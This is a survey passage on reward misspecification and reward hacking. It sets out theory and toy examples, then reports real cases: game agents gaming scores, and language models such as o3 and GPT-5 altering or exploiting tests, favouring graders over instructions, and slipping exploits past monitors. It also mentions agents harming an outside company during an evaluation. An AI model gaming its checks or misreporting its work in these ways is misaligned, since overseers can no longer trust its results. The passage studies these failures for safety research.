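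Expected return is the sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by reward, with later visits discounted. If each policy is a point on a map of these visit counts, each reward function is a slope across it. When two slopes face different directions and neither is flat, some step across the map raises expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill a whole region of the map, so the agent can take that step.

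The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or almost deterministic, because those policies still fill a region. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, so it doesn't fill a region. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues state that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that isn't trivial and doesn't rank the policies identically.

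*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This rules out, for example, sets of only two policies, A and B. If one reward function ranks A above B, any other must rank them in the same order, in the reverse order or equally.

Even a very small set of policies can be useful for evaluating a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. If the best policy earns more than the reference policy under the repaired reward, it doesn't earn less than the reference policy under the true reward.

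The theorem for stochastic policies implies that a reward preserving most but not all of a person's ranking of policies is hackable, unless the person or the reward ranks all policies equally. But the theorem doesn't measure the resulting harm, which can be small. Suppose a safe trip is worth 10 to the person, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −990, but the reward function gives a crash −991. This reward is hackable if the agent can vary its crash risk finely enough. Yet when the agent chooses between driving and parking, the error can lower the expected value of its choice by at most about 0.01, a thousandth of the value of a safe trip.

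Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts conflicts that training is unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks solving climate change below washing dishes, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do the former. They suggest ignoring conflicts below a chosen size, or weighting each conflict by how likely training is to encounter it. In practice, they recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the trained policy before deployment.

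### Why true value can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the same map of visit counts to explain Goodhart's law. The region of possible policies has flat sides and corners, and each corner represents a deterministic policy. Each reward function corresponds to the direction on the map in which its expected return increases fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions disagree, and it is 0 only when they rank all policies identically.

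The delivery robot illustrates the geometry if its true value is a weighted sum of speed and care instead of a sum of square roots of visit counts. The reward still counts only speed, so the robot first speeds up without changing how careful it is. Once it has no more effort to give, it can go faster only by taking less care, so it moves along the edge of the region.

| Speed and care | Reward | True value if care counts double | True value if care counts half |
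|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the true value falls along the edge when the angle between it and the reward is more than 45°, and rises when the angle is less. The angle is about 63° when care counts twice as much as speed, and about 27° when care counts half as much.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew random pairs of reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They optimised these proxies with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, full optimisation gave a lower true return than some weaker level of optimisation.

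In the other four-fifths, full optimisation did at least as well as any weaker optimisation. The reward functions were random, so the one-fifth figure doesn't estimate how often a human-written reward causes a drop.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at policy $\pi_i$ if

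$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return under the proxy, $\eta_i$ is the position of policy $\pi_i$ on the map, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction on the map. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. Training stops when this gain is so low that some true reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall.

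In the robot example, $\lVert R \rVert$ is 1. The robot gains 1 per unit of distance at first and about 0.71 along the edge. It stops at the edge if the designer allows for an angle of 63°, whose sine is 0.89, but continues along it if the angle is 27°, whose sine is 0.45.

The rule guards against the worst case, so it can stop training too soon. If the designer allows for 63° but care actually counts half as much as speed, the robot stops at a true value of 8 when it could have reached 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection. It also requires estimating the visit counts, which can be resource-intensive in a large environment.

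### Experiments with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse under a faulty reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and measured the true reward the agents received. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

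| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Did behaviour change suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Health costs count too little | No | No |
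| COVID-19 restrictions | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell sharply at a certain network size, where the agents began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. People who test a small agent may therefore have no warning of what a larger one will do.

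In one traffic task, cars controlled by the agent had to join a busy road. The proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true goal was a short average commute. Agents with smaller neural networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road.

Some invented numbers show why stopping increases the reward. If one car merges and all 20 cars then travel at 24 metres per second, the average speed is 24. If that car stops instead and the other 19 travel at 26, the average is 24.7. Over 1.2 km, everyone's commute takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it stops and takes ten minutes, the average commute rises to about 74 seconds.

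In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before people could see much illness. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it also caused political damage, which the proxy reward left out but the true reward included.

Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. Giving traffic agents more precise control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. When a Riverraid agent trained for longer on a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The table shows no fall for that kind of fault as networks grow, so a proxy that seems harmless in larger networks may still do harm with longer training.

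Greater capability sometimes improved outcomes. With the shooting penalty, larger Riverraid agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the original game. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. The experiments do show that a proxy can look reasonable and still fail, because in most cases the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward.

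### Treating means as ends

A small mistake in a reward function can produce very bad behaviour in some environments. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that give the agent credit for reaching a useful intermediate state as well as the goal.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where the true reward is 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then to the goal, where the reward is a large number $M$. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$, but the agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

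Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that always tries to move on earns a true average of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.19}{1.02} \approx 0.19 \text{ per step}.$$

A designer might change the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to 1 to encourage progress. Staying there then earns 1 per step, while continuing to the goal and starting again earns an average of only about 0.21. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any reward above about 0.2 in that state, which is 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

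Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment, using rewards that mix the true reward with each state's value, the future reward expected from it. With any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, optimisation produces the worst possible average if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. They expect similar problems wherever the agent can seldom revisit highly rewarding states but can often visit promising states with low true rewards. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is probably too restrictive for real tasks.

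Potential-based shaping avoids this fault because, without discounting, it adds no reward for staying in the same state. The designer can therefore encourage progress without giving the agent an incentive to wait.

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider rewards that score outcomes regardless of which actions led to them. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the best policy for that reward.

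They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best average result from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower baseline is the result of expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective, which could rearrange the world in ways people would hate.

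Let $v$ be the safety threshold and $u$ a number slightly above the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. A reward function that keeps average performance at or above $v$ must then contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

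bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets grows as good outcomes become harder to find by chance. Dividing by $p$ accounts for the fact that a good outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer has to describe many alternatives.

The size of this bound depends heavily on the numbers used. If $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A requirement that small wouldn't make safe rewards impractical. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The argument for expecting catastrophe therefore depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem.

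The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help the designer judge a similar one. A second version lets the designer describe groups of similar outcomes at once, but still treats the groups as independent. Human preferences are more regular than either version assumes, which could make them easier to specify. The results don't cover a reward that people keep correcting while the agent works.

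As an example of a possible catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few power cuts and passing simulation tests. It could score better by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and altering the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would raise the risk of a major blackout. A designer who noticed this strategy could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible strategies to exclude in advance.

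### Limited optimisation and greater capability

An imperfect reward can still be worth optimising a little. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a mixture of true acceptability and something irrelevant that people happened to favour in the training data:

$$r = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,s.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an answer is acceptable, $s$ is the irrelevant feature, and $\alpha$ is the weight on acceptability. In an invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $s$ measures polish.

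| Answer | Acceptability | Polish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good but plain | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre but polished | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Poor and clumsy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Suppose a language model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. Training multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

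| Optimisation | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Weak ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Moderate ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Strong ($\lambda = 0.02$) | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it removes most of the poor answers. Strong optimisation then replaces nearly all the good answers with ones that are only polished, so most of the improvement disappears.

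Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a reward containing very little information about people's preferences can improve on an uninformed policy if the designer limits optimisation enough. The theorem shows only that a suitable reward and limit exist. Finding them requires an independent measure of true value, because the average reward in the table keeps rising after acceptability starts to fall.

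The 2022 experiments show that greater capability can widen the gap between reward and true value, although the Riverraid agents show that it doesn't always. The 2025 and 2026 papers by Marklund and colleagues add theoretical reasons to expect harm from highly capable agents, but their results are proofs and worked examples, not comparisons of trained agents, so they don't establish how often or how quickly the gap widens in practice. A designer who gives an agent a larger network, better sensors or more training therefore has reason to retest its behaviour, even if the reward function hasn't changed.

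## Reward hacking in games, robots and language models

Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a hackable reward function, obtaining a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend and do not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, including 16 previously undocumented first-hand accounts from the researchers involved.

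### A boat, a robot claw and a simulated body

In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the boat to finish the race ahead of the others, but the reward was the game's own score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

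An agent can score any number of times from a target that reappears. Suppose the whole course is worth 1,000 points and a circuit of the lagoon earns 90 points in 10 seconds. After about two minutes, circling would have earned more than completing the course. A designer who read only the scoring rule could easily miss this, because it depends on where the targets are and how quickly they return. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer has to examine the environment along with the reward.

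OpenAI's second case, from 2017, involved a robot claw that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and an algorithm inferred a reward function from their choices, so nobody had to write one. Because people saw the scene from a single camera angle, the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp. The inferred reward therefore failed to rank a real grasp above a fake one. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

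The simulated body comes from a standard benchmark in which a humanoid must walk forward as fast as possible. A run normally ends when the torso drops below a set height. Batra and co-authors removed that rule while searching for varied ways of walking. They sorted these by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed a value near zero was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

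This result did no harm because the researchers were looking for unusual movements. But it shows that the preference for walking upright was in the rule for ending a run, not in the reward for moving forward. A designer who copied the reward without the rule would lose that preference.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues distinguish between a flawed reward and a flawed environment. When the reward is flawed, the agent follows the rules of the task, but those rules reward the wrong thing. When the environment is flawed, the reward may describe the goal well, but a bug or a missing restriction lets the agent earn reward without doing the task.

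Both problems occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. Agents received one reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

Suppose an enemy unit has 50 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it earns 100 points once, while stripping its shield earns 50 points every time the shield returns. If the reward also subtracted a point for every point the enemy regained, each cycle of stripping and regrowth would earn zero in total. Without discounting, this reward is potential-based shaping, where the potential is the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shield.

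In another experiment on the same benchmark, the researchers used no shaping. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought the battles competently. The agents' rewards rose, which the researchers first took as a sign that the teams were learning to fight. They later changed the boundary so that the program could no longer take over.

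*AI Finds A Way* includes several other cases in which the agent met the stated objective and missed the preference behind it:

| Intended goal | What earned reward | What the agent did | Preference that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win NetHack, a dungeon game, by retrieving an amulet from the bottom | The game's score | Stayed on early levels killing monsters | Getting closer to the amulet |
| Find the Oracle, a character deep in NetHack's dungeon | Standing next to something displayed as the Oracle | Ate a mould that causes hallucinations, so that a monster sometimes looked like the Oracle | Reaching the real Oracle |
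| Explore the world of Pokémon Red | Screens unlike those seen before | Stayed near animated water and flowers | Visiting new places |
| Hide from the other team | Staying out of sight | Ran away forever, carrying a wall for cover | Hiding within a shared play area |
| Keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable | Stable plasma | Used magnetic coils meant for another purpose | Protecting the machine from strain |

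The Oracle agent had a recorded success rate of 40% on a task that earlier methods often failed, and the researchers discovered the trick it was using only when they looked at its behavior. They suspected that it found the trick, which earlier algorithms had not, because it explored more deeply and so came across rarer features of the game. That would fit the evidence that greater capability can expose new faults in a reward.

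The fusion case involved a real reactor. The physicists were impressed by the agent's strategy but asked the researchers not to use it again, fearing that the strain would eventually break the machine. The researchers removed the coils from the agent's controls and retrained it. This was simpler than adding a term for mechanical strain to the reward and working out how much strain a second of stable plasma was worth.

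Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy. To stop the hiding agents from running away, the researchers added both walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. The StarCraft researchers could have penalised agents for leaving the battle instead of changing the boundary. The distinction is still useful because inspecting a reward function can reveal that it rewards the wrong outcome, but not that a simulator lets an agent push a ramp through a wall, as the hiding agents later did.

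### What a collection of cases can show

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. The CoastRunners agent showed that a game's score need not reflect progress in the game, and other designers can check their own tasks for targets that reappear.

A collection of such cases can't show how often rewards fail, because nobody knows how many projects it was drawn from. If 26 cases came from 1,000 comparable projects, the rate would be 2.6%, but if they came from 100,000, it would be 0.026%. Researchers also retell the most surprising stories, which makes reward hacking look more common than it is. But many hacks go unnoticed, or designers fix them without reporting them, which makes it look less common. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

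The same limits apply to *Specification Gaming*, a well-known catalogue that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. Dharna and colleagues call such behaviour "the rule and not the exception". They may be right, but their collection can't establish it. Booth and colleagues counted the people whose rewards worked as well as those whose rewards failed, so their study is better evidence of how common the behaviour is, despite its small sample and toy task.

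In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) also observes that much of the evidence consists of cases noticed after the fact, and offers a controlled experiment instead. A cleaning robot works on a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty, and can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor gives one point for each cell that is empty or covered, up to 24.

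An agent trained on the sensor's reward, with potential-based shaping to help it learn, reached 23 points without taking any dirt to the bin. Osei also wrote two policies by hand, which earned almost the same reward from the sensor when run on 20 layouts. The one that covered dirt averaged 24.0 points and no deliveries, while the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 points and 3.6 deliveries. The experiment shows clearly how the fault works, but Osei built it into the environment on purpose, so the results don't show how often designers make this mistake by accident.

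### Programs that grade language models

When developers train a language model to write code, they often reward it for passing automated tests. They want code that does what the user asked, but a model can sometimes pass by altering the tests, or by writing code that detects them and returns the expected answers.

Most published rates of test exploitation come from benchmarks, which serve as rewards only when someone trains a model on them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, makes this point about its own results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models are not trained on their METR scores, but METR treats exploitation on its tasks as evidence that a model learned to exploit tests during training, presumably in similar environments.

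Some direct evidence also comes from training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote while working on training tasks, including plans to satisfy the checks without solving the problem. The overview was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and most of the figures in it come from other organisations.

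#### METR's tests of o3

METR measured how often OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring of its tasks. o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

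These rates are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then reviewed the results by hand. When it tried both methods on runs by an older model, one found three cases of reward hacking and the other found four, with only two cases in common.

Some cases were hard to classify. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly treated as available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, although they could not have worked.

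METR also changed the instructions for one task and ran o3 20 times with each version, recording how often its first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. Rogero gives the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
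| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. Ignorance of what people wanted is also a poor explanation for the result. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans on another task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could describe the preference that it went on to violate.

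METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way on its tasks, although people could earn money for a high score. People occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

#### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made exploits easy to recognise by using coding tasks that a model couldn't pass honestly. They took two existing sets of coding problems and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version of each task changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the model had violated the instructions.

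They built 349 tasks in each version from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs in large software projects. To ensure these tasks were impossible, they discarded any whose altered tests accepted the original correct solution or the unchanged code. They built another 103 in each version, without this check, from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. A model could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

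OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. It passed 54% of those with contradictory tests, compared with 49% for o3 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 passed only 3 of the 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed answer (2.9%).

The wording of the instructions mattered far more than in METR's experiment. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under strict ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest version told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the passes under that version may reflect a reasonable guess about which instruction took priority. But the rates were also above 85% when the instructions mentioned only the specification and said not to modify the tests.

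On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, strict wording had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's exploitation rate from 66% to 54%. Allowing the model to end the task by asking for human help reduced it to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to nearly zero in the models Zhong and colleagues tested this way, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

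A second language model, used as a monitor, detected 86% to 89% of the exploits on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a model followed a wrong test and claimed that the change kept the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this explanation. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that language-model judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding hidden tests helped little. The two results are compatible if most of the missed exploits were ambiguous ones in large programs.

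#### Comparing the rates

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and tested seven AI agents on them. Telling the agents that their results had to be valid lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. The next table compares the overall rate with other measurements. The last three rows come from studies that Rogero summarises.

| Models and tasks | What the researchers counted | Rate |
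|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | Runs in which the model exploited the scoring | 0.7% |
| o3 on RE-Bench | Runs in which the model exploited the scoring | About 30% |
| GPT-5 on 349 SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests | Tasks passed | 54% |
| Seven agents on tasks with planted shortcuts | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode (METR, 2026) | Attempts that included an attempted hack | About 80% |
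| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro (Cursor, 2026) | Successful runs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Coding sessions with real users (Transluce, 2026) | Sessions with severe misbehaviour | Nearly 2% |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. In the tasks with contradictory tests, a model could succeed only by breaking the instructions. *BAITBENCH* describes its result as a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they are available, but a designer also needs to know how often they are available in ordinary work. The last row is closest to everyday use, but it covers false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight, not test exploitation itself.

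What people want from a model also depends on the setting. An employer might be pleased if a model found an existing fix for a bug instead of writing a new one. But looking up the fix is a fault on SWE-bench Pro, because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself.

Studies also disagree about whether more capable models hack rewards more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same overall trend, but newer Claude models exploited tests less than an older one. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked rewards less.

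When a model often exploits flaws in a benchmark, its score can become nearly meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

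In 2025, METR described the reward hacking it had seen as relatively benign, because it was obvious and usually produced code that plainly didn't work. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, while METR's investigation concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

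### Graders that reject correct answers

Tests can also fail programs that do what the user asked. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, and faulty tests can cause such failures, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

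If developers train a model on tasks like these, a test that rejects every correct solution will reward only programs that fit its mistake. Suppose 30% of the training tasks have this fault, and the model solves 60% of the sound tasks and exploits the tests in half of the broken ones. Then 42% of attempts earn a reward for solving the problem and 15% earn one for exploiting a test. About a quarter of all rewards therefore reinforce exploitation, even though the tests for the sound tasks work perfectly.

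### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also behave badly when its reward function is right. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving a parcel at the correct address and 0 otherwise, and every correct address in training has a blue door. The robot may learn to look for blue doors and then deliver to the wrong house on a street where the correct door is red. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

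A designer can check whether a failure is reward hacking by calculating the reward for the bad behaviour. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored higher than human players, so the reward function was at fault. The robot at the wrong house scores 0, which is the correct reward for a failure. Changing its reward function wouldn't help, but training it with doors of other colours probably would.

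Rogero mentions a 2018 study of models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero counts this as reward hacking. If the diagnoses used in training were correct, it is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the models were rewarded for right answers but learned an unreliable way to reach them.

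Language models may exploit tests for either of two reasons. Training may have rewarded a model for exploiting faulty tests. Or, even if every training test was sound, the model could have learned to aim at passing tests rather than solving problems, because the two always went together in training. The difference would appear only later, on a task with a test the model could exploit.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero describes, suggests that training can teach a model to try to satisfy the grader. The researchers gave o3 different beliefs about what the user, the developer and the grader preferred. When the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed. The result doesn't show whether the training graders were faulty. A developer can find out by checking whether training rewarded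 runs that exploited a test. If it did, the grader needs repair. If it didn't, the training tasks need more cases in which passing the tests and following the instructions require different behaviour, and they should reward following the instructions.

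## Revising a reward function or learning it from people

A single edit can fix some faults in a reward function. For example, a designer can raise a crash penalty until the agent's crash risk is acceptable, or replace a progress bonus with potential-based shaping. But a single edit isn't enough if the reward counts the wrong outcomes or nobody knows how to weigh the right ones. The designer can then rebuild the reward from the outcomes people care about, treat the existing reward as incomplete evidence of what they want, learn a new reward from people's choices, or have a language model write one.

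### Rebuilding the reward from outcomes

In August 2026, Shi and Knox set out a process for people who know what they want from a task but don't know reinforcement learning. It produces a weighted sum of measurable outcomes.

The person first lists everything they want and says why each item matters. Someone planning a route may want to avoid traffic and roadworks because both cause delays, so the two wishes become one objective, minimising travel time. Asking why also helps remove advice about how to do the task, which would otherwise enter the reward as shaping.

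Each objective needs at least one outcome that a computer can measure. If there isn't one, the designer splits the objective into more concrete parts. If the outcome can't be observed during training, the designer measures something that causes it. If an agent could game the measurement, the designer adds other measurements, so that gaming all of them at once would require behaviour close to what people want.

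This usually produces more measurements than the reward needs, so the designer looks for the cheapest set that covers every outcome. The designer draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and gives each measurement a cost. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

Suppose hard braking is the only cause of brake wear, while passenger discomfort depends on hard braking and cabin temperature. Inspecting the brakes costs 4, surveying passengers costs 5, and recording the braking or the temperature costs 1 each. Measuring the two outcomes directly costs 9, but measuring their two causes costs 2 and accounts for both outcomes. In larger graphs, a standard algorithm efficiently finds the cheapest set of variables to measure.

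Measuring the causes of discomfort instead of discomfort itself saves money but can distort the reward. If a stop at twice the force is four times as unpleasant, a penalty proportional to force counts that stop as only twice as bad. The designer can fix this by penalizing the square of the force, but only after noticing the problem.

The last step finds the weights by asking the person to choose between invented trajectories. Each answer rules out the weights that imply the opposite choice. For example, a reward might subtract the toll in dollars and $w$ for each minute of travel, where $w$ is known to lie between 0 and 2.

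| Would you pay this toll to save 10 minutes? | Answer | Remaining range for $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | 1.00 to 2.00 |
| $15 | No | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| $12.50 | Yes | 1.25 to 1.50 |

Each question halves the range, so ten questions would narrow it to about a fifth of a cent. If the reward function has more terms, the possible weights fill a region with several dimensions, and each question cuts through the centre of that region. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

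Because the trips are invented, the designer can round the figures and choose comparisons that are easy to picture. Shi and Knox also count it as an advantage that the answers never conflict, since each question concerns only weights that earlier answers haven't ruled out. But this means the method can't detect a mistake. If a minute is worth $0.80 to the person and they wrongly accept the $10 toll, they will refuse every later offer, and the range will narrow toward $1.00. Repeating an early question at the end would help catch such mistakes and take little time.

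The process addresses several faults that the driving audit found, including missing outcomes, double counting and weights that nobody had compared with people's preferences. However, Shi and Knox report no user study or other experiment. It is still unclear whether people can answer the questions reliably and designers can draw accurate causal graphs for real tasks.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

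Even a carefully built reward may fail in conditions its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They use the term "inverse reward design" for the task of inferring the true reward from this evidence.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight across it.

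Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, with weights $w$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde{w}$. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average feature totals when the robot acts on $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment $\tilde{M}$. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}).$$

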